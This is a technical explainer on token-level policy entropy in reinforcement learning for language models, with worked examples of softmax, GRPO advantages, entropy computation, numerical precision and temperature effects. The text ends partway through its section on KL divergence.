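# Token-level policy entropy in reinforcement learning for language models

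## Language models as policies that choose tokens

Token-level policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text. It is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one continuation and high when many continuations share it. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning compute the entropy at every step of the responses a model generates, average it, and plot the average over the course of training. They interpret the curve as a sign of how much the model still explores and how predictable its output has become. Whether the curve supports either interpretation depends on what the entropy measures, and therefore on how a language model produces text.

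### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments such as a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, which in current models has on the order of a hundred thousand entries. Given some text, the model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and their sum is not fixed.

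The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, their sum is 11.107, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave them unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.718 times as probable. Every token has a nonzero probability, but in a real vocabulary most are so improbable that they are never sampled in practice.

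To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the longer text, and the program draws again. This repeats until the program draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The generated text is called a response. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can yield a different response each time, and an early draw can change every later distribution.

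In reinforcement learning, an agent in a given state picks an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, since it gives a probability for each possible action in each state. The reward usually arrives only once, after the last token.

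When a language model picks a token, the next state is always the old text with that token added to the end, whereas a robot taking a step may slip and end up somewhere else. For a given prompt, all the randomness therefore comes from the policy's token distributions, which makes their entropy a natural quantity to log.

### Learning from one math problem

This curve attracts the most attention in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program, rather than a human judge or a learned scoring model, grades the output by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running generated code against tests.

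For example, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 17,000 problems for *DAPO*, an openly released training system for mathematical reasoning, and rewrote them so that every answer is an integer, which a program can check without parsing formulas. One original problem asks for the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. Its answer has the form k − m√n, so the rewritten problem asks for k + m + n, and the reference answer is 19.

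The example shows, probably unintentionally, that the grading checks only the final integer and none of the reasoning before it. It gives the original answer as 11 − 2√6, but completing the square gives 11 − 6√2. The error doesn't change the final integer, because 11, 2 and 6 add up to 19 in either order.

In training, the policy generates a group of responses to this prompt, sixteen in *DAPO*. Each response that ends in 19 gets a reward of +1, and the others get −1. Suppose four are right. The program then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the average for its prompt.

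The standard way to do so is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), relies on a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict future reward. GRPO does without this network and compares each response with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

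With four right answers out of sixteen, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses rewards of 1 and 0, which give the same advantages because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. A right response gets a larger advantage when right responses are rarer. If only one of the sixteen were right, its advantage would be +3.87, and each of the other fifteen would get −0.26.

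If all sixteen responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Yu and colleagues discard such prompts and keep sampling until they have filled the batch with prompts that have mixed results. GRPO calculates advantages by comparing responses within a group, which is why, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often draw far more responses per prompt than older methods do; Shao and colleagues drew 64.

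The update changes the model's parameters so that tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and tokens in responses with a negative advantage become less probable. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage. A false start that the model later corrected is therefore reinforced as much as the correction, and sound algebra in a failed response is penalized along with the rest. These errors can average out only over many responses. Because the probabilities at each step must sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others, which is how rewarding correct answers changes entropy.

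Training programs often make several updates from one batch of responses (Yu and colleagues make sixteen), and each update moves the policy further from the one that generated the data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping to limit this drift, using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The objective stops improving once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a negative one. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, training with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training without any such limit averaged −0.39, in large part because one task went very badly.

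With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 improves the objective only up to 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping restrains the incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself. Because all tokens share the same parameters, an update for one token can still push another past its limit.

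### Shannon entropy in nats

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the standard measure of how uncertain a random draw is. It is easiest to begin with a single outcome. An outcome of probability p has a surprisal of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as p shrinks. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

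With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. (With base 2 it would be the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

For a fair coin, each side has a surprisal of ln 2, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and tails 2.303. The entropy is their probability-weighted average, 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats, which is less than half that of the fair coin. Most of it (0.230) comes from tails, the less likely side. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

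Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the options. A 50/50 choice between "so" and "therefore" has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the same as a 50/50 choice between a method that solves the problem and one that does not.

Choosing the next token is like tossing a coin with a hundred thousand possible outcomes instead of two, and the same formula gives the token-level entropy. The next section works through the formula for a single step. Researchers plot the average of these values over many steps and many responses.

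### From a bonus to a gauge

Entropy entered reinforcement learning as a deliberate addition. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) optimized several test functions with variants of REINFORCE, a simple family of methods that make well-rewarded actions more probable. One variant, which was also designed to keep entropy high, did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks.

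Twenty-five years later, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play Atari games and navigate mazes. They added the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the objective, and found that this improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on a poor course of action. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation never finds out what the alternatives would have earned. Schulman and colleagues included the same entropy bonus as an optional term in PPO, but left it out when they compared clipping with other methods.

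Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, now a branch of the field, includes the entropy term in its objective. Taricco (2026) reviews this work in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and notes that researchers often call the weight on the entropy term the "temperature". That weight differs from the temperature that divides a language model's logits, which is the only one relevant here.

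In March 2025 Yu and colleagues reported that a plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, reached only 30 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition exam. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model. Entropy fell quickly during the GRPO run, and for some prompts the sampled responses became nearly identical. The team listed this entropy collapse among several faults, along with noisy rewards and unstable training, and their repaired system scored 50. To address the entropy collapse, they loosened the upper clipping limit, which raised the score from 36 to 38. The other repairs account for the remaining 18 points of improvement, at least in the order in which the team added them.

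Two months later, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the claim more general in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They reported that entropy dropped sharply early in training across many runs with no intervention to prevent it, and that performance levelled off each time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reproduced the drop in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model specialized in mathematics, average entropy started at about 0.25, plunged within the first 50 training steps and then fell to almost zero. Even before reinforcement learning, the model's average entropy per token was lower than that of a toss of the bent 90/10 coin.

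### Exploration and predictability

Most people who log average entropy use it to gauge exploration. Xu and colleagues call it "a global summary of the policy's exploration level". GRPO gives this reading some support because it relies on differences in reward within a group of responses. Sixteen near-copies of one response will nearly always get the same reward, which leaves nothing to compare. Yu and colleagues treat entropy as a key metric and want to keep it within a range, because the policy stops exploring when entropy is too low and tends to produce gibberish and repetition when it is too high.

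Some researchers not only measure entropy but also use it in the training reward. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies training with as few as 32 problems from a specialized field such as medicine. Entropy falls lower with so few problems than with a thousand. The method mixes in general-knowledge questions and adds a reward for responses in the specialized field whose step-by-step entropy resembles that of responses to the general questions. This makes sense only if entropy tracks something useful, and Taricco warns that high token entropy need not mean useful exploration.

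*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) introduces policy entropy as a measure of how predictable or random an agent's actions are. When entropy is near zero, someone who knew the model's probabilities and all the preceding text could guess the next token almost every time. This doesn't mean they could predict the answer from the prompt alone.

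Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, links the sharp drop in entropy to overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning a wider gap between how confident a model is and how often it is correct. Low entropy can come from confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting, and in Taricco's view, telling which requires knowing the stage of training and the kind of task.

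## Computing the entropy of a single generation step

Before it averages anything, a training program computes one entropy for each step of each response. The formula is the one for the coin, with the whole vocabulary in place of heads and tails. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, write it for step t as

Hₜ = −Σⱼ pₜ,ⱼ ln pₜ,ⱼ, where pₜ = softmax(zₜ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the division changes nothing, and the examples below keep it there.

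Wang and colleagues stress that entropy is a property of the distribution at a step, not of the token sampled from it. If "so" occurs twice in a response, the entropy will usually differ between the two steps because different text precedes them.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, A to D, with logits 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to Z = 78.40.

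| Token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.696 | 0.362 | 0.252 |
| B | 3 | 0.256 | 1.362 | 0.349 |
| C | 1 | 0.035 | 3.362 | 0.117 |
| D | 0 | 0.013 | 4.362 | 0.056 |

The last column adds up to an entropy of 0.773 nats (0.774 from the rounded entries). B contributes more than A, although A is almost three times as probable. The quantity −p ln p peaks at a probability of about 0.37 and falls towards zero on both sides, so when the second most probable token has a sizeable probability, it often adds more entropy than the most probable one.

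### The form that programs use

Programs rarely compute the sum as written. Let z now stand for the logits after division by T. The softmax gives ln pⱼ = zⱼ − ln Z, and substituting this into the definition yields

H = −Σ pⱼ (zⱼ − ln Z) = ln Z − Σ pⱼ zⱼ

The last step works because the probabilities sum to one. In the example, ln Z is 4.362 and the probability-weighted average of the logits is 4 × 0.696 + 3 × 0.256 + 1 × 0.035 + 0 = 3.589. The difference is again 0.773.

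The source code of verl uses this form and labels it "numerically stable". The direct form can fail on very improbable tokens. A computer rounds a small enough probability to zero, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and zero times minus infinity is undefined, so one such token makes the whole step's entropy undefined. This happens when the token's logit is about 17 below that of a dominant token in the 16-bit format float16, or about 104 below in the 32-bit format float32. In the rewritten form, the same token contributes zero times a finite logit, which is zero.

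Large logits cause the opposite problem, since e to the power of 89 is already too big for float32. The standard log-sum-exp routine therefore subtracts the largest logit, m, before taking exponentials and adds it back afterwards:

ln Z = m + ln Σ exp(zⱼ − m)

With m = 4, the exponentials in the example become 1, 0.368, 0.050 and 0.018. They add up to 1.436, whose logarithm is 0.362. Adding 4 gives 4.362, as before.

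Texar, a text-generation library from 2018, computes entropy directly from the probabilities and adds 0.00000001 to each one to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The effect is negligible for four tokens, but over a vocabulary of 152,000 it can raise the computed entropy by up to 0.028 nats, even at a step where the policy is certain.

### The effective number of choices

An even choice among N tokens has an entropy of ln N, so the exponential of any entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce it. This effective number of choices is also called perplexity. In the example, exp(0.773) is about 2.2, so the policy's entropy is slightly higher than that of an even choice between two tokens, even though it has four tokens available and gives one of them 70% of the probability.

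Entropy cannot be negative, because each term −p ln p is zero or positive. It is zero only when one token has all the probability. It is largest when all tokens are equally likely, and then it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of ln(1/p), and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The weighted average of 1/p is the number of tokens, so entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. The maximum is 1.386 nats for four tokens and 11.9 nats for 152,000, roughly the vocabulary size of Alibaba's Qwen models. In trained models, entropy is near the bottom of that range at most steps.

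An effective number of two does not always mean that the policy has two likely candidates. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats. A distribution that gives one token a probability of 93.5% and splits the remaining 6.5% equally among a thousand others also has an entropy of about 0.69 nats. With that distribution, the policy samples one of the thousand other tokens about once in fifteen draws and otherwise picks the same token.

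The sum of the squared probabilities distinguishes the two cases. It is the probability that two independent draws produce the same token, which is 0.50 for the even choice and 0.87 for the favourite with the long tail. verl also has a function for this sum, but its Chinese-language settings reference, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists it as off by default.

### Entropy and the surprisal of the drawn token

Surprisal is easy to mistake for entropy because both are measured in nats and have one value per step. In the four-token example, the surprisal is 0.362 if the program draws A and 4.362 if it draws D, while the entropy is 0.773 in both cases. Entropy is the expected surprisal, so the average surprisal over many draws from the same distribution approaches 0.773, although no single draw has that value.

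Surprisal also takes much less computation to obtain, because the engine that generates the responses can return the log-probability of each token it draws. The GRPO training code in Hugging Face's open-source library TRL, *grpo_trainer.py*, keeps only this number from the generation engine vLLM at each step. Averaging these numbers and flipping the sign gives an estimate of average entropy without summing over the vocabulary.

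The surprisal of a single sampled token is a noisy estimate of the entropy. In the example, its standard deviation is 0.78 nats, as large as the entropy itself. Averaging 100 independent draws still leaves a standard error of 0.078 nats, and reducing that to 1% of the entropy takes about 10,000 draws. The full sum gives the step's exact entropy without sampling.

Surprisal can vary more from draw to draw in one distribution than in another with the same entropy. In the even two-way choice, both tokens have a surprisal of 0.693, so a single draw is enough to find the entropy. For the favourite with the long tail, which has the same entropy, the surprisal is 0.067 on most draws and 9.6 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

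The noise from individual draws hardly matters when averaged over a whole batch. With three million tokens, and every step like the four-token example, it would shift the average by only about 0.0004 nats. Averages of both quantities still depend on which texts the policy generated. Computing the full entropy is worthwhile mainly for individual steps and short responses.

A more serious problem arises once training has changed the policy, because average surprisal estimates the entropy only if the tokens come from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. Suppose an exaggerated update raises A's logit from 4 to 5. The distribution becomes more concentrated, and its entropy falls from 0.773 to 0.474. But if the program uses the new policy to compute the surprisal of tokens drawn from the old one, the expected average is 0.864. The estimate rises because B, C and D are still as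 frequent in the old data as before, but the new policy finds them less likely.

Wang and colleagues compute the full entropy from the policy being trained, even when an earlier version of it generated the text. This gives the exact entropy of the current policy at each step, though the current policy might now reach some of those points in the text less often.

### Memory

The full sum needs a logit for every vocabulary entry at every step. Liu and colleagues used batches of 128 prompts with 8 responses each and up to 3,072 tokens per response, which is at most 3,145,728 steps per batch. With a vocabulary of 152,000, a table of all the probabilities for a batch of that size would have about 478 billion entries and take up 1.9 terabytes in float32. Their eight 80-gigabyte GPUs had 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The entropies, at one number per step, would fit into 13 megabytes.

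Training programs therefore process a batch in smaller parts, but even those can be large. *Memory-efficient log-probabilities*, a documentation page for the training library AgileRL, gives the size of the table for 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens and a 152,000-token vocabulary as about 5 gigabytes, which corresponds to two bytes per entry. Sheng and Zheng's *Performance Tuning Guide* for verl, another training library, lists the memory needed for entropy as a separate item to tune.

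The usual remedy is to process the steps in chunks. Each step's entropy depends only on that step's logits, so the program can compute the entropies for one chunk, discard the intermediate results and move on to the next. verl has a version of its entropy function, off by default, that handles 2,048 steps at a time. One float32 array for a chunk of that size takes about 1.2 gigabytes, and the calculation needs several. A function on Hugging Face also avoids holding the full softmax in memory, with a default chunk size of 1.

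Chunking the entropy calculation doesn't reduce the memory taken up by the logits if the model has already produced them for the whole batch. AgileRL avoids producing them all at once. It stops the model just before its last layer, which turns an internal vector for each position into logits, and then applies that layer to a few positions at a time. AgileRL describes this for the log-probability of the drawn token, but it would work equally well for entropy, since ln Z and the average logit at each position also depend only on that position's logits.

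Memory use also depends on whether the entropy is only monitored or is part of the training objective. TRL computes it with gradient tracking switched off, so the intermediate results can be discarded immediately. With an entropy bonus, they are needed again to compute the entropy's gradient. verl can recompute them at that point instead of storing them, which saves memory but requires extra computation. This option is also off by default.

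### Number precision

Language models usually run in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. The most common one, bfloat16, has the same range as float32 but only two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125.

This formula avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it can be inaccurate at low precision because it subtracts two numbers of similar size. Adding 20 to all four logits in the example leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged, but the formula now subtracts 23.589 from 24.362. Rounded to bfloat16, these become 23.625 and 24.375, and the difference is 0.75 instead of 0.773. An error of that size is tolerable here, but many steps have a true entropy well below 0.1, and for them the rounding error can exceed the entropy itself or even make the result negative.

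verl's chunked function converts each chunk to float32 first. Its plain function uses whatever format it receives, although a comment elsewhere in the same file warns that log-sum-exp is unstable in bfloat16. Converting everything at once would be expensive, because, as PyTorch's documentation for its torchtune library notes, it doubles the memory. The code in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.distributed.model_utils*, part of the chipmaker's training library NeMo RL, also converts inside the loop when it computes log-probabilities, so that a complete float32 copy never exists.

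Converting logits to float32 can't restore digits already lost to rounding in the model's last layer. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of TRL's documentation, mentions that the MiniMax M1 model runs this layer in float32 during generation to match training more closely. It also explains that generation and training engines are mathematically identical but can give different outputs because of precision and hardware-specific optimizations. Logged entropy comes from the training engine, so it describes a slightly different distribution from the one that produced the text.

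### When only the top probabilities are available

Sometimes the full logits are unavailable, for instance when a generation engine returns only the k most probable tokens at each step. Summing −p ln p over those k tokens then underestimates the entropy. The size of the error depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens.

Suppose the top k tokens cover 99% of the probability. The entropy missing from a sum over only those tokens is smallest if a single token holds the remaining 1%, at 0.01 × ln(1 / 0.01) = 0.046 nats. It is largest if the 1% is spread evenly over the rest of a 152,000-token vocabulary, at 0.01 × ln(152,000 / 0.01) = 0.165 nats.

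No unlisted token can be more probable than the least probable listed token, which narrows the range. If the last listed token has a probability of 0.0001, the missing 1% must be spread over at least 100 tokens. The lower bound then rises to 0.01 × ln(1 / 0.0001) = 0.092 nats.

An error of this size is minor for a step with an entropy of 2 nats, but large relative to the total at a low-entropy step. If a single listed token has 99% of the probability, it contributes only 0.010 nats, while the true entropy lies between 0.056 and 0.175 nats. The unlisted tokens therefore contribute more than four fifths of the entropy. Late in training, most steps can be like this, so a fixed coverage of 99% gives the worst relative accuracy when entropy is lowest.

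### AEnt's clamped entropy

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, excludes the least probable tokens from the entropy calculation. The method, AEnt, is a form of entropy bonus. At each step, it ranks the vocabulary by probability, drops a fixed share of the tokens from the bottom, recomputes the softmax over the rest and takes the entropy of the result, which Shen calls the clamped entropy.

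Dropping a quarter of the tokens in the example removes D. Renormalizing gives the other three tokens probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the clamped entropy is 0.714 nats instead of 0.773. Removing the least probable tokens and renormalizing can never raise the entropy. The plain top-k sum differs because it omits terms without renormalizing the remaining probabilities.

Shen's reason is that ordinary entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so an entropy bonus pulls each token's probability towards 1/152,000. In a game with few moves, this can raise the probability of a good move that the policy has neglected, but in a language model nearly all of the tokens it promotes are wrong. The bonus also adds a term to Shen's bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. For a prompt with a single best response, that term is the weight of the bonus times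 the response length times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Going from 100 possible actions to 152,000 multiplies the logarithm by only 2.6, so by this formula response length can matter more than vocabulary size.

Shen tested AEnt with two models of about 1.5 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. The first, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 45.0% after plain GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. The second, a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, averaged 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4% respectively. Some of the differences amount to only a few answers. On AIME 2024, for example, the first model scored 21.7% with AEnt and 19.2% with GRPO, a difference of three correct answers in 120 attempts.

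Clamping probably doesn't account for the whole gain. In the first experiment AEnt dropped 33% of the vocabulary, which lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. The dropped tokens also have so little probability in a trained model that they barely affect its entropy. Another difference is that AEnt adjusts the weight of the bonus during training. From the third pass through the data, the weight was between 0.006 and 0.009, while the ordinary bonus had a fixed weight of 0.002. The larger weight might explain some of the gain, but the automatic adjustment probably doesn't, because AEnt scored about as well with a constant weight. Shen's results do give some support to clamping, since the share of dropped tokens affected the scores and AEnt beat the other methods at each share he tried.

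### What current libraries compute

Both verl and TRL run the prompt and the finished response through the model in one pass after generation. This yields the logits for all steps in parallel, so neither library needs to record full distributions while the policy generates text. The logits at each position describe the next token, so both libraries shift them by one place to align them with the response tokens. The first entropy of a response comes from the last position of the prompt, and the libraries discard the logits at the response's final token.

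Both then divide the logits by the temperature before they compute the entropy. In TRL, a comment above the division identifies this as the sampling temperature. In verl, the division appears in *dp actor*, Hugging Face's copy of the library's code for updating the policy. It overwrites the logits instead of creating a second array, to avoid running out of memory. The logged entropy is therefore that of the distribution at the sampling temperature, not that of the unscaled model. Liu and colleagues train Qwen3 models in verl with a sampling temperature of 0.7, so the library should report the entropy at 0.7.

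Like temperature, top-k and top-p sampling can change the distribution during generation. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. verl's logit-processing code contains lines for both, but the developers have commented them out with a note to add them back. TRL's entropy calculation also applies only the temperature. If a run uses top-k or top-p sampling, these libraries still compute the entropy over the full vocabulary, so the result includes tokens that could not have been drawn.

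The settings in NVIDIA NeMo RL's *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils* let the training side apply the same temperature, top-k and top-p as generation when it computes log-probabilities. An entropy computed from these filtered logits would describe the distribution the tokens were sampled from. The calculation would need care, because filters usually exclude a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. The term p × z then becomes zero times minus infinity, a product that the log-sum-exp form otherwise avoids.

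## How temperature changes the entropy of a single step

The worked examples so far all use T = 1. Changing the temperature while keeping the same logits usually changes the distribution and its entropy. People who generate text with language models use temperature to control randomness. This is accurate for a single step, because raising the temperature with fixed logits never lowers the entropy. The size of the change depends on the shape of the distribution.

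### The tempered softmax

With temperature included, the softmax is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the logits by T widens the gaps between them when T is below 1 and narrows them when T is above 1. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is 2.718 times as likely as the other at T = 1, 7.389 times as likely at T = 0.5, and 1.649 times as likely at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

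The same distribution can also come directly from the probabilities at T = 1. Since exp(z/T) is exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, and exp(z) is proportional to the token's probability, the formula becomes

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the two forms are equivalent, so temperature can be applied even if only the probabilities are available. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the four-token example's probabilities of 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013 and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 and 0.0003.

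As T approaches 0, the exponent grows without limit, every other token's probability vanishes relative to that of the most probable one, and the entropy approaches 0. If two tokens tie for most probable, they share the probability equally and the entropy approaches ln 2. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so generation programs usually pick the most probable token at that setting. As T approaches infinity, all the divided logits approach 0, the distribution approaches uniform, and the entropy approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

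Between these limits, a token's probability can rise and then fall as T increases. Raising T lowers the probability of tokens whose logit is above the current probability-weighted average and raises the probability of those below it. In the example, B's probability rises at first, peaks at 0.309 near T = 2.2, and then falls towards 0.25.

### The derivative of entropy with respect to temperature

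The derivation is shortest with β = 1/T, which physicists call the inverse temperature. Let m be the probability-weighted average of the undivided logits and let Z be Σ exp(βzⱼ). The entropy is then

H = ln Z − βm

The first term changes with β at the rate

d(ln Z)/dβ = Σ zᵢ exp(βzᵢ) / Z = Σ pᵢ zᵢ = m

By the product rule, the second term, βm, changes at the rate m + β dm/dβ. The two m's cancel:

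dH/dβ = m − m − β dm/dβ = −β dm/dβ

To find dm/dβ, note that ln pᵢ = βzᵢ − ln Z. Each log-probability therefore changes at the rate zᵢ − m, and each probability at the rate pᵢ(zᵢ − m). Summing over the vocabulary gives

dm/dβ = Σ zᵢ pᵢ (zᵢ − m) = Σ pᵢ zᵢ² − m² = Var(z)

This is the variance of the undivided logits, with each token weighted by its tempered probability. So dH/dβ = −β Var(z). Because β = 1/T changes with T at the rate −1/T², the chain rule gives

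dH/dT = (−Var(z) / T) × (−1 / T²) = Var(z) / T³

For fixed logits, entropy never falls as T rises, because T is positive and a variance cannot be negative. Entropy stays constant only if the variance is zero, which requires all the logits to be equal.

Several groups have published this proof. Mattei and Loureiro differentiate with respect to β, as do Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Let It Calm*, a study of temperature schedules for RLVR. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) differentiate with respect to T in *Learning While Staying Curious*. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove the same relation for the softmax inside a model's attention layers and describe it as well known in thermodynamics.

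Mattei and Loureiro also describe a stronger result from 1965. For every k, the combined probability of the k most probable tokens never increases as T rises. In the example, the top two tokens together have 99.3% of the probability at T = 0.6, 95.3% at T = 1 and 88.1% at T = 1.5. Other common measures of spread therefore change in the same direction as entropy. For instance, the sum of squared probabilities, which is lower when the distribution is more spread out, never rises with T.

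The guarantee applies to a single step with fixed preceding text. Temperature also affects which texts the policy generates, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which the entropy of the whole response falls as T rises over part of its range.

### The four-token example at other temperatures

With logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the example has these values:

| T | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | Var(z) | dH/dT |
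|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.836 | 0.158 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.478 | 0.193 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.773 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| 1.5 | 0.582 | 0.299 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 1.006 | 1.169 | 0.346 |

The effective number of choices rises from 1.6 at T = 0.6 to 2.2 at T = 1 and 2.7 at T = 1.5.

At T = 1 the derivative equals the variance, about 0.60 nats per unit of temperature. The entropies in the table are consistent with this value. Entropy rises by an average of 0.74 nats per unit between T = 0.6 and T = 1, and by 0.47 between T = 1 and T = 1.5. Over the narrower interval from T = 0.9 to T = 1.1, it rises from 0.710 to 0.830 nats, or 0.60 per unit.

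The slope at T = 1 predicts entropy poorly at distant temperatures. A straight-line extrapolation to T = 1.5 gives an entropy of 1.075, which is 0.07 too high. Across the table, the slope falls as T increases, even though the variance rises, because T³ grows faster. The slope peaks at about 1.25 near T = 0.32 and is small at very low temperatures, where token A has almost all the probability.

### Why some steps respond more than others

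A token's surprisal at temperature T is ln Z − zᵢ/T, so the variance of the surprisal is Var(z)/T². The derivative can therefore also be written as

dH/dT = Var(surprisal) / T

Entropy responds most to temperature at steps where the surprisal varies most from draw to draw. In the example, the surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.78 at T = 1, so its variance is again about 0.60.

Raising A's logit from 4 to 10 makes the step nearly certain, and setting all four logits equal makes it uniform. The three steps respond very differently when T rises from 1 to 1.2:

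| Step | Logits | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 1.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 10, 3, 1, 0 | 0.009 | 0.027 | +0.018 |
| Contested | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.773 | 0.882 | +0.109 |
| Uniform | all equal | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |

Raising the temperature triples the nearly certain step's entropy, but the gain is only 0.018 nats because the entropy starts so low. The contested step gains six times as much. The uniform step gains nothing because its entropy is already at the maximum.

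Distributions with the same entropy at T = 1 can have different entropies at other temperatures. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.693 nats at every temperature. A distribution with a 93.5% favourite and a thousand equally likely alternatives has nearly the same entropy at T = 1, but its entropy rises to 2.33 nats at T = 1.2. Each alternative's logit is about 9.6 below the favourite's, and dividing that gap by 1.2 raises the alternatives' combined probability from 6.5% to 25.5%.

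A long tail of unlikely tokens can also make a nearly certain step much less certain at higher temperatures. Suppose one token's logit is 20 higher than that of each of 152,000 others. Together, the others have 0.03% of the probability at T = 1, 0.9% at T = 1.2 and 20% at T = 1.5. The entropy rises from 0.007 nats at T = 1 to 2.85 nats at T = 1.5. Real tails aren't flat, but the calculation shows why a high temperature can produce nonsense even where the model has an obvious next token.

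### The closest distribution with the required entropy

There are many ways to raise a distribution's entropy to a given value. One could mix in a uniform distribution, for example, or move probability from the favourite to a single rival. Mattei and Loureiro explain that tempering changes the original distribution least, if the change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

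Here p is the original distribution and q is the new one. The divergence is how much more surprising a token drawn from q is, on average, under p than under q. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

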